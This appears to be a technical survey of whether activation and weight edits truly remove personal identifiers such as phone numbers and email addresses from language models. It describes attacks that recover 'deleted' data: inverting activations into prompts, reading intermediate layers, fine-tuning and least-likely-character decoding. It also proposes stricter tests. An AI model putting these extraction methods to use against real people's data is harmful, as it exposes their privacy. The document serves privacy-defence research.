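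Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even without an ablation. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Each layer also adjusts its correction to the size of the previous layer's contribution, so if an edit removes part of that contribution, the next layer may correct less and partly offset the edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, numbers, dates and punctuation were among the tokens with the most corrections, and phone numbers and addresses consist largely of such tokens.

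Later layers can also restore a direction that an edit has removed. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) removed the average direction of a model's activations at layer 6. The direction's strength returned to normal by layers 26 to 30, because every layer's average output points partly along it. Removing it at all the measured layers from 6 onwards disturbed the model's predictions about eight times as much as removing it at layer 10 alone. All inputs share this direction, so its return restores no personal information. An identifier's direction could regain information only if some layer after the edit could read another copy of that information. Concept scrubbing edits every layer to prevent this, but it can badly damage the model's predictions.

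### Reconstructing the prompt from activations

An attacker who receives activations can try to recover the whole text, so they may not need to look for the identifier. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests this for systems that run the first layers on a user's device and send the activations to a server. An attacker who has the weights can search for input embeddings that produce matching activations, then pick the token nearest to each embedding.

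They recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, with a token-matching score (F1) of 86.88 out of 100. On prompts of at most 63 tokens given to Llama-2, they recovered 53% exactly from layer 2, 32% from layer 16 and 4% from the last layer.

Projecting out one direction should do little to stop this. An attacker who knows the direction v can apply the same projection to every candidate text. If the activations of the true text and a candidate differ by a vector d at some token, the squared distance between them after the projection is

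‖d‖² − (v·d)²

The attacker loses only the part of the difference between two texts' activations that lies along v. The texts become impossible to tell apart only if, at every token, their activations differ only along v, and Llama-3-8B has 4,095 other dimensions in which they could differ. An edit could therefore leave a probe unable to detect that a text contains a phone number while the attacker could still reconstruct the text and read the number.

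Dong and colleagues tested quantisation (storing the activations less precisely), dropout, noise in the input embeddings and differential privacy noise, but not a projection. An attacker without access to the weights can train a second model to translate activations into text. None of these defences stopped this attack without also greatly reducing the usefulness of the original model.

The results are less alarming for exact identifiers than for general content. An F1 of 86.88 means roughly one token in eight is wrong, and a single wrong digit makes a phone number useless. Every long prompt recovered from Llama-3 contained at least one error, typically a near-synonym such as "boyfriend" for "friend". Other models were more exposed. At the best setting for each of two sets of long programming prompts, the researchers recovered 64% and 50% of the prompts perfectly from the middle layer of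 Qwen2.5-Coder.

### "Deleted" facts within twenty guesses

Changing the weights doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, as Patil and colleagues showed in an early test. They took facts with one-token answers that the language model GPT-J could produce, and used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would output "dummy" instead. Then they tried to recover the original answers.

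An attack in their tests produces a set of B candidate answers and succeeds if the true one is among them:

success at B = (number of facts whose true answer is in the candidate set) / (number of facts)

They gave three reasons for allowing several candidates. An attacker may be able to check each guess, as with a password. An attacker could also act on every guess, for example by harassing someone at every possible email address. And a person who asks a company to delete their address is unlikely to be satisfied if the model still lists it among 20 possibilities.

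Two of the attacks used the model's output matrix to convert activations at intermediate layers into token probabilities. Head projection took the most probable tokens at each layer as candidate answers, and probability delta took those whose probability changed most from one layer to the next. These attacks worked because the "deleted" answer often became more probable in the middle layers and disappeared only near the last layer. A third attack rephrased the question and needed no access to the activations. The table shows success rates with 20 candidates for different training objectives.

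| Objective of the weight edit | Head projection | Probability delta | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Lower the probability of the true answer | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Keep the answer out of the top tokens at intermediate layers | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Spread probability evenly at intermediate layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| Lower the probability of the true answer, for rephrased questions too | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% |

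Training on automatic rephrasings of the question protected only against the exact wordings used. Spreading the probability evenly cut the success rate of the best attack on activations from 38% to 2.4%, but did not protect against rephrased questions. Its effect also depended on the editing method, and with MEMIT, which changes several layers, 34% to 39% of the answers were still recoverable from the activations.

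A correct answer within 20 guesses is weaker evidence that a deleted fact remains in the model when there are few plausible answers. There are eight common blood types, so 20 guesses will always include the right one, but 20 random guesses at a nine-digit number have about a 1 in 50 million chance of including it. The facts in these tests were general knowledge, and some had few plausible answers, such as the name of a country, so some of the successes may be good guesses rather than traces of the deleted fact.

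### What fine-tuning brings back

Later researchers tested whether more training restores what an edit removed. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that erasure methods fail partly because they change only the MLP layers. A token's embedding carries some knowledge before the first layer runs. The embedding of "Hogwarts", for instance, is closely tied to Harry Potter.

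Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings of the relevant tokens into a sum of shared features. It finds the features that occur mostly in tokens from texts about the target concept, and subtracts them:

new embedding = old embedding − δ × (sum of the concept's features in that token)

where δ sets the strength of the edit. EMBER changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any concept.

They erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and World War II, from the model. They then fine-tuned it on a few paragraphs about each concept and asked it multiple-choice questions with four options, on which guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.4% before any erasure.

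| Erasure method | After erasure | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which trains the model to scramble activations about the concept | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP, which trains the model to suppress SAE features | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| Removal of MLP features with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU appeared to have erased the concepts completely, but a little training restored most of the lost accuracy. EMBER roughly halved that gain, which suggests that some of the knowledge had survived in the embeddings.

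It's less clear how much this matters for personal data. Everyone's phone number uses the same digits, so the embedding of a digit can't contain Ann's number. The embedding of a rare surname with its own token could hold more information about a person. But Suslik and colleagues caution that embeddings may be a poor target for very narrow or rare concepts, and most private individuals fit that description.

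Such recoveries could also occur because the model relearns the answers from the fine-tuning text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, ruled this out in a test with real names and email addresses from the Enron corpus. They trained models on these pairs, then on Wikipedia text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. Next, they had each model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on the guesses it ranked most likely, without showing it any true pairs. Across six models, this raised the share of target addresses recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points.

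The most informative result comes from Li and colleagues, who applied the same fine-tuning updates to two versions of one model. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the version that had previously been trained on the addresses and did not rise in the version that had not, so the gain depended on what the model had learned before. But the attack worked much less well when the pairings were random or after deliberate unlearning. It may be a greater threat to addresses that follow a pattern than to phone numbers.

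### Editing the weights to remove personal data

Two methods from 2025 change the weights to protect particular people's identifiers. One of them, Private Memorization Editing, by Ruzzetti and colleagues, starts from training passages that make the model reproduce an identifier. It finds a final activation that would make the model write a harmless substitute, such as "mail@domain.com", then divides the required change among the layers in proportion to how much each contributed to the original output.

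At each layer, the method treats the second weight matrix of the MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the vector that enters the matrix, and a value is the vector that comes out. The change to the matrix is

Δ = (V* − V₀) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

where K* holds the keys for the private passages, V₀ their current values, V* the values that lead to the substitute, and K₀ the keys for ordinary text from Wikipedia. The first factor is the change the developer wants. The inverse at the end limits the change along directions that ordinary text uses heavily, so most other text should be unaffected.

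Ruzzetti and colleagues compared this with GRACE, which leaves the weights unchanged and replaces one layer's output when the input matches a stored prompt. They fitted both methods on 200-token prompts from the training text, then attacked GPT-J with prompts of three lengths. The table shows how many real email addresses the model produced.

| Length of the attacker's prompt | No edit | GRACE | Private Memorization Editing |
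|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 353 | 313 | 1 |
| 100 tokens | 476 | 386 | 1 |
| 200 tokens | 537 | 7 | 0 |

GRACE worked only at the prompt length it was fitted on, while the weight edit worked at all three. Projection applies to every prompt without needing to recognise it, so GRACE's result isn't a fair guide to how projection would perform. The weight edit also did little damage, raising perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.88 to 10.89 when it was used to protect email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses together. It didn't make the model leak identifiers that it hadn't leaked before, as zeroing neurons had.

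Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, make a smaller change. They look for the token in an identifier that most helps the model predict the rest. If H_k is the model's loss on token k, they choose the token with the largest

D_k = (H_k − H_(k+1)) / H_k

One method tries to remove a phone number from a model's weights by targeting a single digit. In the number (713) 853-6247, it chooses the 8 after the area code, which is hard for the model to predict, although the next digit is easy. The method trains the model to make the chosen digit less likely, then trains it on a false number for the same person. This second step repairs most of the damage that the first does to the model's writing.

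The table gives results for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the Enron emails. The risk score averages results from three attacks, including rephrasing, and gives partial credit for nearly correct numbers. GPT-4o graded the model's email writing from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Phone number risk score | Perplexity | Email writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| DEPN, which zeroes neurons | 5.7 | 77.2 | 2.0 |
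| Unlearning the whole number | 0.0 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 |
| Proactive Privacy Amnesia | 0.0 | 16.0 | 5.2 |

The result depended on which token was targeted. Always targeting the first token of the number left a risk score of 26.7. Street addresses were harder to protect. Their risk score fell from 60.8 to 7.3, and the grade for email writing fell from 5.0 to 3.6.

These results are better than those of most activation edits, but they still measure only what the model writes. Ruzzetti and colleagues used one query per identifier and acknowledge that repeated queries need more study. Kuo and colleagues went further by training soft prompts, vectors placed before the text and optimised to extract identifiers. Neither group looked for the identifiers in intermediate activations or tried to restore them by fine-tuning. Both methods edit the weights, but the evidence mainly shows that they suppress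 the identifiers in the model's output.

### Weight edits leave traces too

Defenders of activation edits can reply that changing the weights may hide an identifier without deleting it. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model to memorise the year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number of 400 invented people, then applying five unlearning methods to some of them.

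After unlearning with one of the methods, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. Hu and colleagues then looked only at the scores for letters and digits, and chose the least likely character at each step. This recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes. The unlearning method had pushed the true characters to the bottom of the ranking, where a model that had never seen the postcodes would not be expected to put them. An attacker who knows the unlearning method can therefore recover postcodes by choosing the lowest-ranked characters.

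Earlier research had restored forgotten general knowledge by reducing the precision of the weights, but the same method recovered little of this private information. Results for one type of information may not apply to another, so developers need to test the type they want to protect.

Proactive Privacy Amnesia also lowers the probability of a true token, and its evaluation didn't include this kind of attack. Llama-2 had an address risk score of 16.0 before fine-tuning on the Enron emails, because naming the right state or city raises the score. After fine-tuning and the privacy edit, the score was 7.3, so the edited model avoided the true addresses more than the original model did. The false addresses might explain this, since they steer the model towards other places, but systematic avoidance can still reveal information about the true addresses. A fixed substitute has a similar drawback,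 because a model that answers "mail@domain.com" reveals that a developer probably edited that record.

Weight edits also have practical limits. Private Memorization Editing requires the original training text and a list of identifiers that the model is known to leak, so it can't protect someone whose leak nobody has found. Ablating a direction for an identifier type could protect that person too. Ruzzetti and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to retrain a large model from scratch each time a leak is found. Deleting Ann's number from the weights also doesn't protect it when a user types it into a prompt. In that case, the relevant protection is to edit the activations or keep them private.

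An activation edit can therefore be enough if the operator keeps the weights and unedited activations private and the edit still works when questions are rephrased. The operator also needs to control access to fine-tuning, because the attack in *Sleeping Secrets* requires the ability to fine-tune the model and see the probability it assigns to each token. A company could give its customers both without releasing the weights.

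## Does the direction encode this identifier, or would any edit have done the same?

An edit may stop a model from writing Ann's phone number because the direction encoded the number, or because the edit disrupted the model so much that it can no longer write phone numbers, or much else. How much this difference matters depends on what counts as removal. Someone who cares only about the output can accept any edit that stops the leaks and leaves the model useful. If the identifier must disappear from the activations, whether the edit works depends on the choice of direction. Razdan and Balamurugan found that a new probe was as accurate after projecting out a random direction as before. Even ablating the right direction isn't enough for someone who wants the data out of the weights.

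The claim that an edit removed an identifier is a claim about the direction, so it needs evidence that another edit of the same size would not have removed the identifier too.

### Information that a probe finds and the model doesn't use

Researchers often offer a probe as their first evidence for a direction, and this evidence can be strong. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes built to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The system passes each message through Llama 3.1 8B, turns the activations after layer 12 into SAE features, and uses a probe to classify every token. The probe reached an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines the share of identifiers found with the share of reported identifiers that are real. Llama 3.1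 8B scored 51% when the researchers prompted it to find the identifiers itself.

The probe is meant to filter PII out of messages before further processing, so the PII only has to be decodable from the activations, and Goodfire does not claim to erase it from them. The gap between 96% and 51% suggests that much of the information the probe uses never reaches the model's own answers. The classifier was also a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, so it has no single set of weights that could serve as a direction to ablate.

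Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it and seeing what changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this for six grammatical properties in BERT. They applied INLP to the final activations, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any edit, BERT was right about 94% of the time. The table shows five of the properties.

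| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named-entity label, such as person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
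| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing information about where phrases began did not hurt BERT's performance, even though a probe could easily detect it. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property hurt performance.

The last row shows why the control is necessary. Removing grammatical relations cut accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random cut it by 82, so the 87-point drop alone doesn't show that BERT relied on grammatical relations. The named-entity labels are the closest to identifiers. For them, removing random directions did little damage, which supports the claim that BERT uses them.

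Elazar and colleagues added a second control to detect edits that remove too much. They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained its last step. If the edit had removed only the label, accuracy should recover. It did for most properties, but for grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the edit had removed other information too.

A property that seems unused in one setting may be used in another. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and on hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The result can also depend on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three methods on three properties. With INLP, random projections did more damage than the targeted edit for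 two of them. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, which remove far fewer dimensions. A targeted edit can therefore fail the control because it removes too many dimensions, even if the model uses the property.

### SAE features against edits of the same size

Lee and colleagues applied matched controls to the kind of SAE edit that *PrivacyScalpel* introduced. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on invented clinical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They trained SAEs at three layers of each model, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. With four identifier types, this gave 36 cases. For each case they used ten patients to select one feature, then tested it on 50 others with nine prompt wordings, including some in Korean and some in JSON.

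At every token, the edit was

h′ = h − 2zw

where z is the feature's value and w is its decoder vector. The control replaced only the direction:

h′ = h − 2‖zw‖r

where r is a random vector of length one, the same for all tokens in a prompt. Both edits therefore have the same size, and both do nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive.

Random control directions may push activations to places that no real text would, which could harm the model for reasons unrelated to PII. For four cases, the researchers therefore added a second control, in which r was the decoder direction of another feature from the same SAE. They tried 20 such features for each case.

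They used two measures. One was the change in the average log-probability of the identifier's tokens. The other was a rank cost:

rank cost = sum of log₂(rank) over the identifier's tokens

If the three tokens of a name rank first, fourth and eighth among the model's predictions, the rank cost is 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. The rank cost matters because a token can become less probable and still be the model's first choice, and the model will then usually still write it.

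Seventeen of the 36 edits met the log-probability criterion, a drop of at least 0.3. The full test also required the rank cost to rise by at least 1 and both effects to be at least five times those of the random control. Only one edit passed the full test, the one for names at layer 16 of Llama. Two more would have passed if the effects had needed to be only twice as large as the control's.

The table shows the four cases with both controls, all for names. The three middle columns give the change in log-probability, where a more negative number means stronger suppression. MedQA is a set of four-option medical exam questions, so guessing would score 25%.

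| Model and layer | Selected feature | Random direction | Average of 20 other SAE directions | Other SAE directions that suppressed more | MedQA accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 | 45.5% → 46.5% |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 | not tested |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 | 57.0% → 23.5% |
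| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 | 60.5% → 34.5% |

Gemma's layer 20 shows the first way edits failed. Editing the selected feature made names much less likely, but every control edit made them even less likely. At the same layer, the random control suppressed IDs, phone numbers and email addresses more than the selected features did. The name edit also lowered the model's score by 26 points on medical questions unrelated to the patients, so it can hardly have been specific to names. In Qwen, the edit reduced MedQA accuracy to chance.

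In the second kind of failure, the selection procedure chose the same feature for all four identifier types. This happened in three of the nine combinations of model and layer, including layer 8 of Llama. The Llama feature was about equally active on names, IDs, phone numbers and email addresses, yet ablating it suppressed names more than twice as much as the others. None of these shared features passed the full test. The Llama feature did better than the purely random direction but worse than most of the other SAE directions, so comparing it only with the random direction would have made it look better than it was.

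The one success shows that a feature can pass the test. The feature at layer 16 of Llama worked with all nine wordings, while equal edits along other directions did almost nothing. With 36 cases, one would expect one or two features to beat 20 comparable directions by luck, but not by a factor of 150. The edit was still a weak privacy measure, because an attacker with a few guesses might still get the name. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a drop of 1.06 means that the name's tokens became on average about a third as likely. The rank cost rose by 1.47, which multiplies the product of the tokens' ranks by 2.8.

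These results don't directly refute *PrivacyScalpel*. Lee and colleagues edited one feature at a time, whereas Frikha and colleagues ablated up to 2,000, and a group of features might be specific even if no single one is. Lee and colleagues also used fairly small SAEs, which reconstructed the activations of PII tokens badly at the deepest layers of Llama and Qwen, with errors of 36% to 39%. Their patients were fictional, and they didn't attack the edited models with extraction prompts. But *PrivacyScalpel* didn't test edits of equal size in other directions, so those edits might have had the same effect.

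### How much of the effect passes through a feature

In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues used log-probability both to select the features and to evaluate them. They therefore ran a second study, selecting the features most often active on the token just before the identifier. They tested these features with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third.

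The study used two versions of each note. One, x₁, contained the patient's real identifier y, and the other, x₀, contained a different identifier of the same type. The total effect of the change was

total effect = log P(y | x₁) − log P(y | x₀)

The researchers then ran the model on x₁ again with the feature f set to zero at that token:

remaining effect = log P(y | x₁, f = 0) − log P(y | x₀)

If the whole effect passes through the feature, nothing remains. If none of it does, the remaining effect equals the total.

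Lee and colleagues tested five features for each of the 36 cases on 50 pairs of notes, which took 9,000 runs. For 150 of the 180 features, the total effect was large enough to analyse. For 146 of these (97.3%), the effect that remained was between half and twice what remained after an equal edit in a random direction. They count these 146 features as indistinguishable from random.

That criterion is loose. If ablating a feature removed 40% of the effect and ablating a random direction removed none, 60% and 100% of the effect would remain. The ratio would be 0.6, so the feature would count as matching random. The averages are more informative. For email addresses in Gemma, the total effect was 2.580. Ablating a candidate feature left 2.504 on average, and the random edits left 2.574. The features therefore carried about 3% of the effect and the random directions about 0.2%, so the features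 had a small effect but one far too small to explain how Gemma produced the addresses.

The total effect, which Lee and colleagues use to measure memorisation, is also an uncertain measure of it. Both versions of a note are identical up to the identifier, so the model must make the same prediction for its first token. The difference can come only from later tokens, where x₁ contains the correct beginning of the identifier and x₀ contains a wrong one. The large effects for email addresses may arise partly because the start of an address helps the model predict the rest.

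### A direction that carries more than one property

A direction can outperform random directions without being specific to one property. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* shows this in experiments on race, gender and age. GPT-4o wrote conversations that hinted at a user's group through foods, hobbies and similar cues, and matched conversations without these hints. A model recommended five films at the end of each conversation, and GPT-4o then labelled the films it associated with each group. The direction for race was the average difference in activations between conversations with and without racial cues.

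In one test, conversations with Qwen3-8B contained cues to both race and age. Projecting out the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.060, or about a third of a film per list. A random edit of the same size at each token raised the share by 0.009. Projecting out the race direction was therefore a clear success by the standard of the previous experiments.

At higher strengths, the edit also lowered the share of age-associated films, by almost as much as the share of race-associated ones. When the researchers targeted gender in conversations with cues to gender and age, the share of age-associated films fell by 0.128 and the share of gender-associated films by only 0.030. They had tried to prevent this by making each direction perpendicular to the other before the edit, but that wasn't enough, probably because the information about age wasn't confined to the average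 age direction.

Other models gave better results. Targeting gender in Mistral-7B lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 and changed the share of race-associated films by only 0.004. Overall, the edit significantly reduced the targeted content in 7 of 18 settings and left the other property unchanged in 3 of those 7.

The Mistral result shows that the direction could control the output selectively, but it isn't quite evidence about removal. The edit subtracted α times the activation's projection onto the direction, so a component c became (1 − α)c, which is zero at α = 1. The drop of 0.169 came at α = 5, which replaces c with −4c, reversing its sign and quadrupling its size. At α = 1, gender-associated films fell by only 0.009.

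### An identifier type is not one person's identifier

The feature that passed every test in Llama lowered the probability of 50 different patients' names, so it is a feature for patients' names in general, as expected from how the researchers selected it. This result provides little evidence about whether the activations still reveal which patient a note concerns.

The difference between type and value can be written as a product:

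P(Ann's address) = P(an address comes next) × P(Ann's address, given that an address comes next)

An edit along a direction for "an email address comes next" can make the model less likely to write an address without changing how likely that address is to be Ann's. Suppose, for example, that the model writes an address 50% of the time and 40% of those addresses are Ann's, so it writes Ann's address 20% of the time. If the edit cuts the 50% to 1%, the model writes Ann's address 0.4% of the time, and an output test will show a fiftyfold improvement. But 40% of the addresses it writes are still Ann's, so an attacker who can make an address come next, for instance by supplying its first few letters, may recover most of what the edit seemed to remove.

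Researchers can test whether an edit affected a person's specific address or only addresses in general by comparing the real address with invented ones in the same format. If they all become less likely by the same factor, the edit acted on addresses in general. If the real address was more likely than the invented ones before the edit but no longer is, the edit also affected that specific address. The usual measure, average log-probability over the true identifiers, can't distinguish these cases.

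Some features are narrower than a type but still don't pick out a person. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) identified 12 SAE features for male first names, and the same feature responded to different variants of a name. Intervening strongly enough on such a feature almost always made the model drop the name from its text. Such an edit could hide the name "Michael", but it would affect every Michael and leave the surname alone.

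The closest work to a feature for one individual is that of Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known entities, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation by subtracting the neuron's average on general text and dividing by its standard deviation there. Then they ranked the neurons by

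score = (average activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

which favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for Barack Obama was in layer 2. Multiplying its activation by −3 lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test, including 26 of the 48 for people.

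They also tested whether activating a neuron was enough to recover the facts. In questions that the model could answer, they replaced the name with "X" and set the activation at X to the average for all entities. With no further change, the right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 1.8% of the questions. Activating the right entity's neuron raised this to 63.3%, while activating another entity's neuron left it at 1.8%. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, which suggests that it responds to more than one exact spelling.

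This is much better evidence than a probe or a drop in leakage, but it has gaps. Multiplying by −3 reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it. The suppression test compared Obama with another person, but it didn't compare editing Obama's neuron with making an equally large edit elsewhere. In the sufficiency test, the researchers chose the best strength for each entity, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. The causal effects were also weaker in the other six models tested.

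The list of neurons also raises doubts about whether each neuron is specific to one entity. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. In these cases the neuron may respond to the shared word. The 48 "people" include David, Paul and Peter, so a neuron for one of them may respond to everyone with that first name. All 200 entities are also famous. Obama's name appears in a vast number of contexts in the training data, but a private person's phone number may appear in just one email thread. Yona and colleagues found the clearest effects for popular entities, so there's little reason to expect a dedicated neuron for Ann.

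### Swapping one person for another

A more direct test of a direction is to swap its component between two inputs. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, described this idea in an Alignment Forum post. If a direction encodes a concept, any activation splits into a component along the direction, which depends only on the concept, and a remainder, which depends on everything else. For example, replacing the component in the activation for "his favorite color is" with the one from "her favorite color is" should make the model continue as if it had read "her".

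In GPT-J, the direction found by an ordinary gender probe did badly on this test. Fabien then used gradient descent to find a direction that made the swap succeed, and this direction also worked on harder sentences and on French ones. He measured its effect on unrelated concepts to check whether it encoded too much besides gender. He later became less enthusiastic about the method because it did much worse on automatically generated pairs of sentences, and ablating the direction didn't consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

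Training a direction to make swaps succeed can produce what *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. The direction can combine two parts of the activation: one that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but is the same for both inputs. Swapping along this direction changes the output, even though the network never used the first part to produce it.

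*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example, adapted here to Ann and Ben. Ann's activation is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 0), and the output depends only on the second entry. Replacing Ben's whole activation with Ann's changes nothing, since the second entry is 0 for both. But replacing only Ben's component along v = (0.71, 0.71) with Ann's does change the output. Ann's component is 0.71 and Ben's is 0, so Ben's activation becomes 0.71v = (0.5, 0.5), which raises the second entry by 0.5. The model uses no information that distinguishes Ann from Ben, yet this result makes it look as if v carries such information and the model uses it.

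The example also suggests swapping the whole activation at the same place as a check. The swap requires no training, so its effect can come only from the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that on CausalGym, a benchmark of mostly grammatical tasks, a popular method for learning directions typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. The method's training objective rewarded larger effects. When they changed the objective to target the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared.

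A direction trained to change how often a model writes Ann's number needs a comparison between swapping only the component along that direction and swapping the whole activation. If swapping the component has the larger effect, this suggests that the direction is partly an illusion, not that it is purer. A smaller effect is weaker evidence that the direction encodes the number, because a direction can be partly an illusion without exceeding the effect of the full swap.

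### What evidence for one person's identifier would need

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out four conditions for saying that a set of directions encodes a concept. Erasure means that the rest of the activation contains no information about the concept, and encapsulation means that the directions contain all of it. Stability means that the rest of the activation keeps all other information, and containment means that the directions contain none of it. Most privacy evaluations check something like erasure, which deleting the entire activation would achieve perfectly, and use general benchmarks to check something like stability.

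These conditions are hard to meet even for simple concepts. Guerner and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to control whether two language models wrote singular or plural verbs in English, but not to control grammatical gender in French.

For Ann's phone number, a convincing case would include all of the following:

1. **New contexts.** Researchers find the direction with one set of texts about Ann and test it on others, with different wordings and with misspellings of her name.
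2. **Necessity.** Setting the component to zero or to its average makes the model less able to produce her number. Reversing the component's sign is a different test.
3. **Sufficiency and swaps.** Moving Ann's component into a prompt about Ben makes the model produce Ann's number. The researchers report the effect of swapping the whole activation alongside.
4. **Matched controls.** Edits of the same size at the same tokens, along random directions and other learned ones, do much less.
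5. **Similar people.** The edit leaves the numbers of Ann's namesakes and colleagues alone.
6. **Other facts about Ann.** The model can still say where she works. If it can't, the direction concerns Ann as a person and not her number.

The number of controls limits how strong the fourth kind of evidence can be. If Ann's direction were no different from 20 control directions, it would still have a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all. Trying many candidate directions makes it more likely that one will do so by chance, so someone who does this should use many more controls.

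This example, with invented numbers, shows how the tests separate explanations that look the same from the output alone. A model recalls Ann Kowalski's phone number in 80% of new prompts. It recalls the phone numbers of Ann Novak, who has the same first name, and of Ann Kowalski's colleagues equally often. Researchers try four directions, with edits of equal size.

| Edit | Ann Kowalski's number | Ann Novak's number | Colleagues' numbers | General questions |
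|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Random directions | 74% | 75% | 74% | 69% |
| Direction A | 9% | 11% | 10% | 45% |
| Direction B | 9% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Direction C | 9% | 12% | 78% | 70% |
| Direction D | 9% | 78% | 79% | 70% |

Ablating each of the four directions reduces the leak from 80% to 9%, which is 65 points lower than with random edits. Ablating direction A does this by damaging the model. Ablating direction B stops the model from recalling anyone's phone number, so B relates to phone numbers in general. Ablating direction C affects the model's recall for people called Ann. Only direction D could be specific to Ann Kowalski.

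The researchers then test direction D with swaps. Moving the whole activation from a prompt about Ann Kowalski into one about Ben makes the model give her number 60% of the time. Moving only the component along D does so 50% of the time, and moving components along random directions does so 1% of the time. This supports the claim that D carries most of what the model uses at that layer to produce her number. If moving the component along D had worked 75% of the time, more often than moving the whole activation, the researchers would have had to suspect the way they trained D. If ablating D also stops the model from giving Ann Kowalski's job, D is closer to an entity cell than to a representation of her phone number.

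None of the studies described here ran all six tests on a private person's identifier. Yona and colleagues ran versions of several of them, but on famous names and general facts.

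## Does information correlated with the identifier count as leakage?

Suppose an edit removed every trace of Ann's name from a model's activations. The activations could still encode her employer, town, age and writing style, which together may identify her even though none does alone. Researchers disagree about whether an edit that leaves this information in place has failed. The answer determines what an edit has to remove and, in some cases, whether any edit could remove it.

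### How few facts it takes

Attributes that narrow down who someone is without naming them are known as quasi-identifiers. Their effect can be measured in bits. If a fraction p of the remaining candidates fit a fact, learning that fact supplies

bits = log₂(1/p)

so one bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of eight billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits. This table uses invented but ordinary figures for Ann:

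| What an attacker learns | Share of remaining people who fit | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lives in a town of 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 80,000 |
| She works for a large local employer | 1 in 400 | 8.6 | 200 |
| She is 34 | 1 in 40 | 5.3 | 5 |
| She is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| She never capitalises sentences | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 0.1 |

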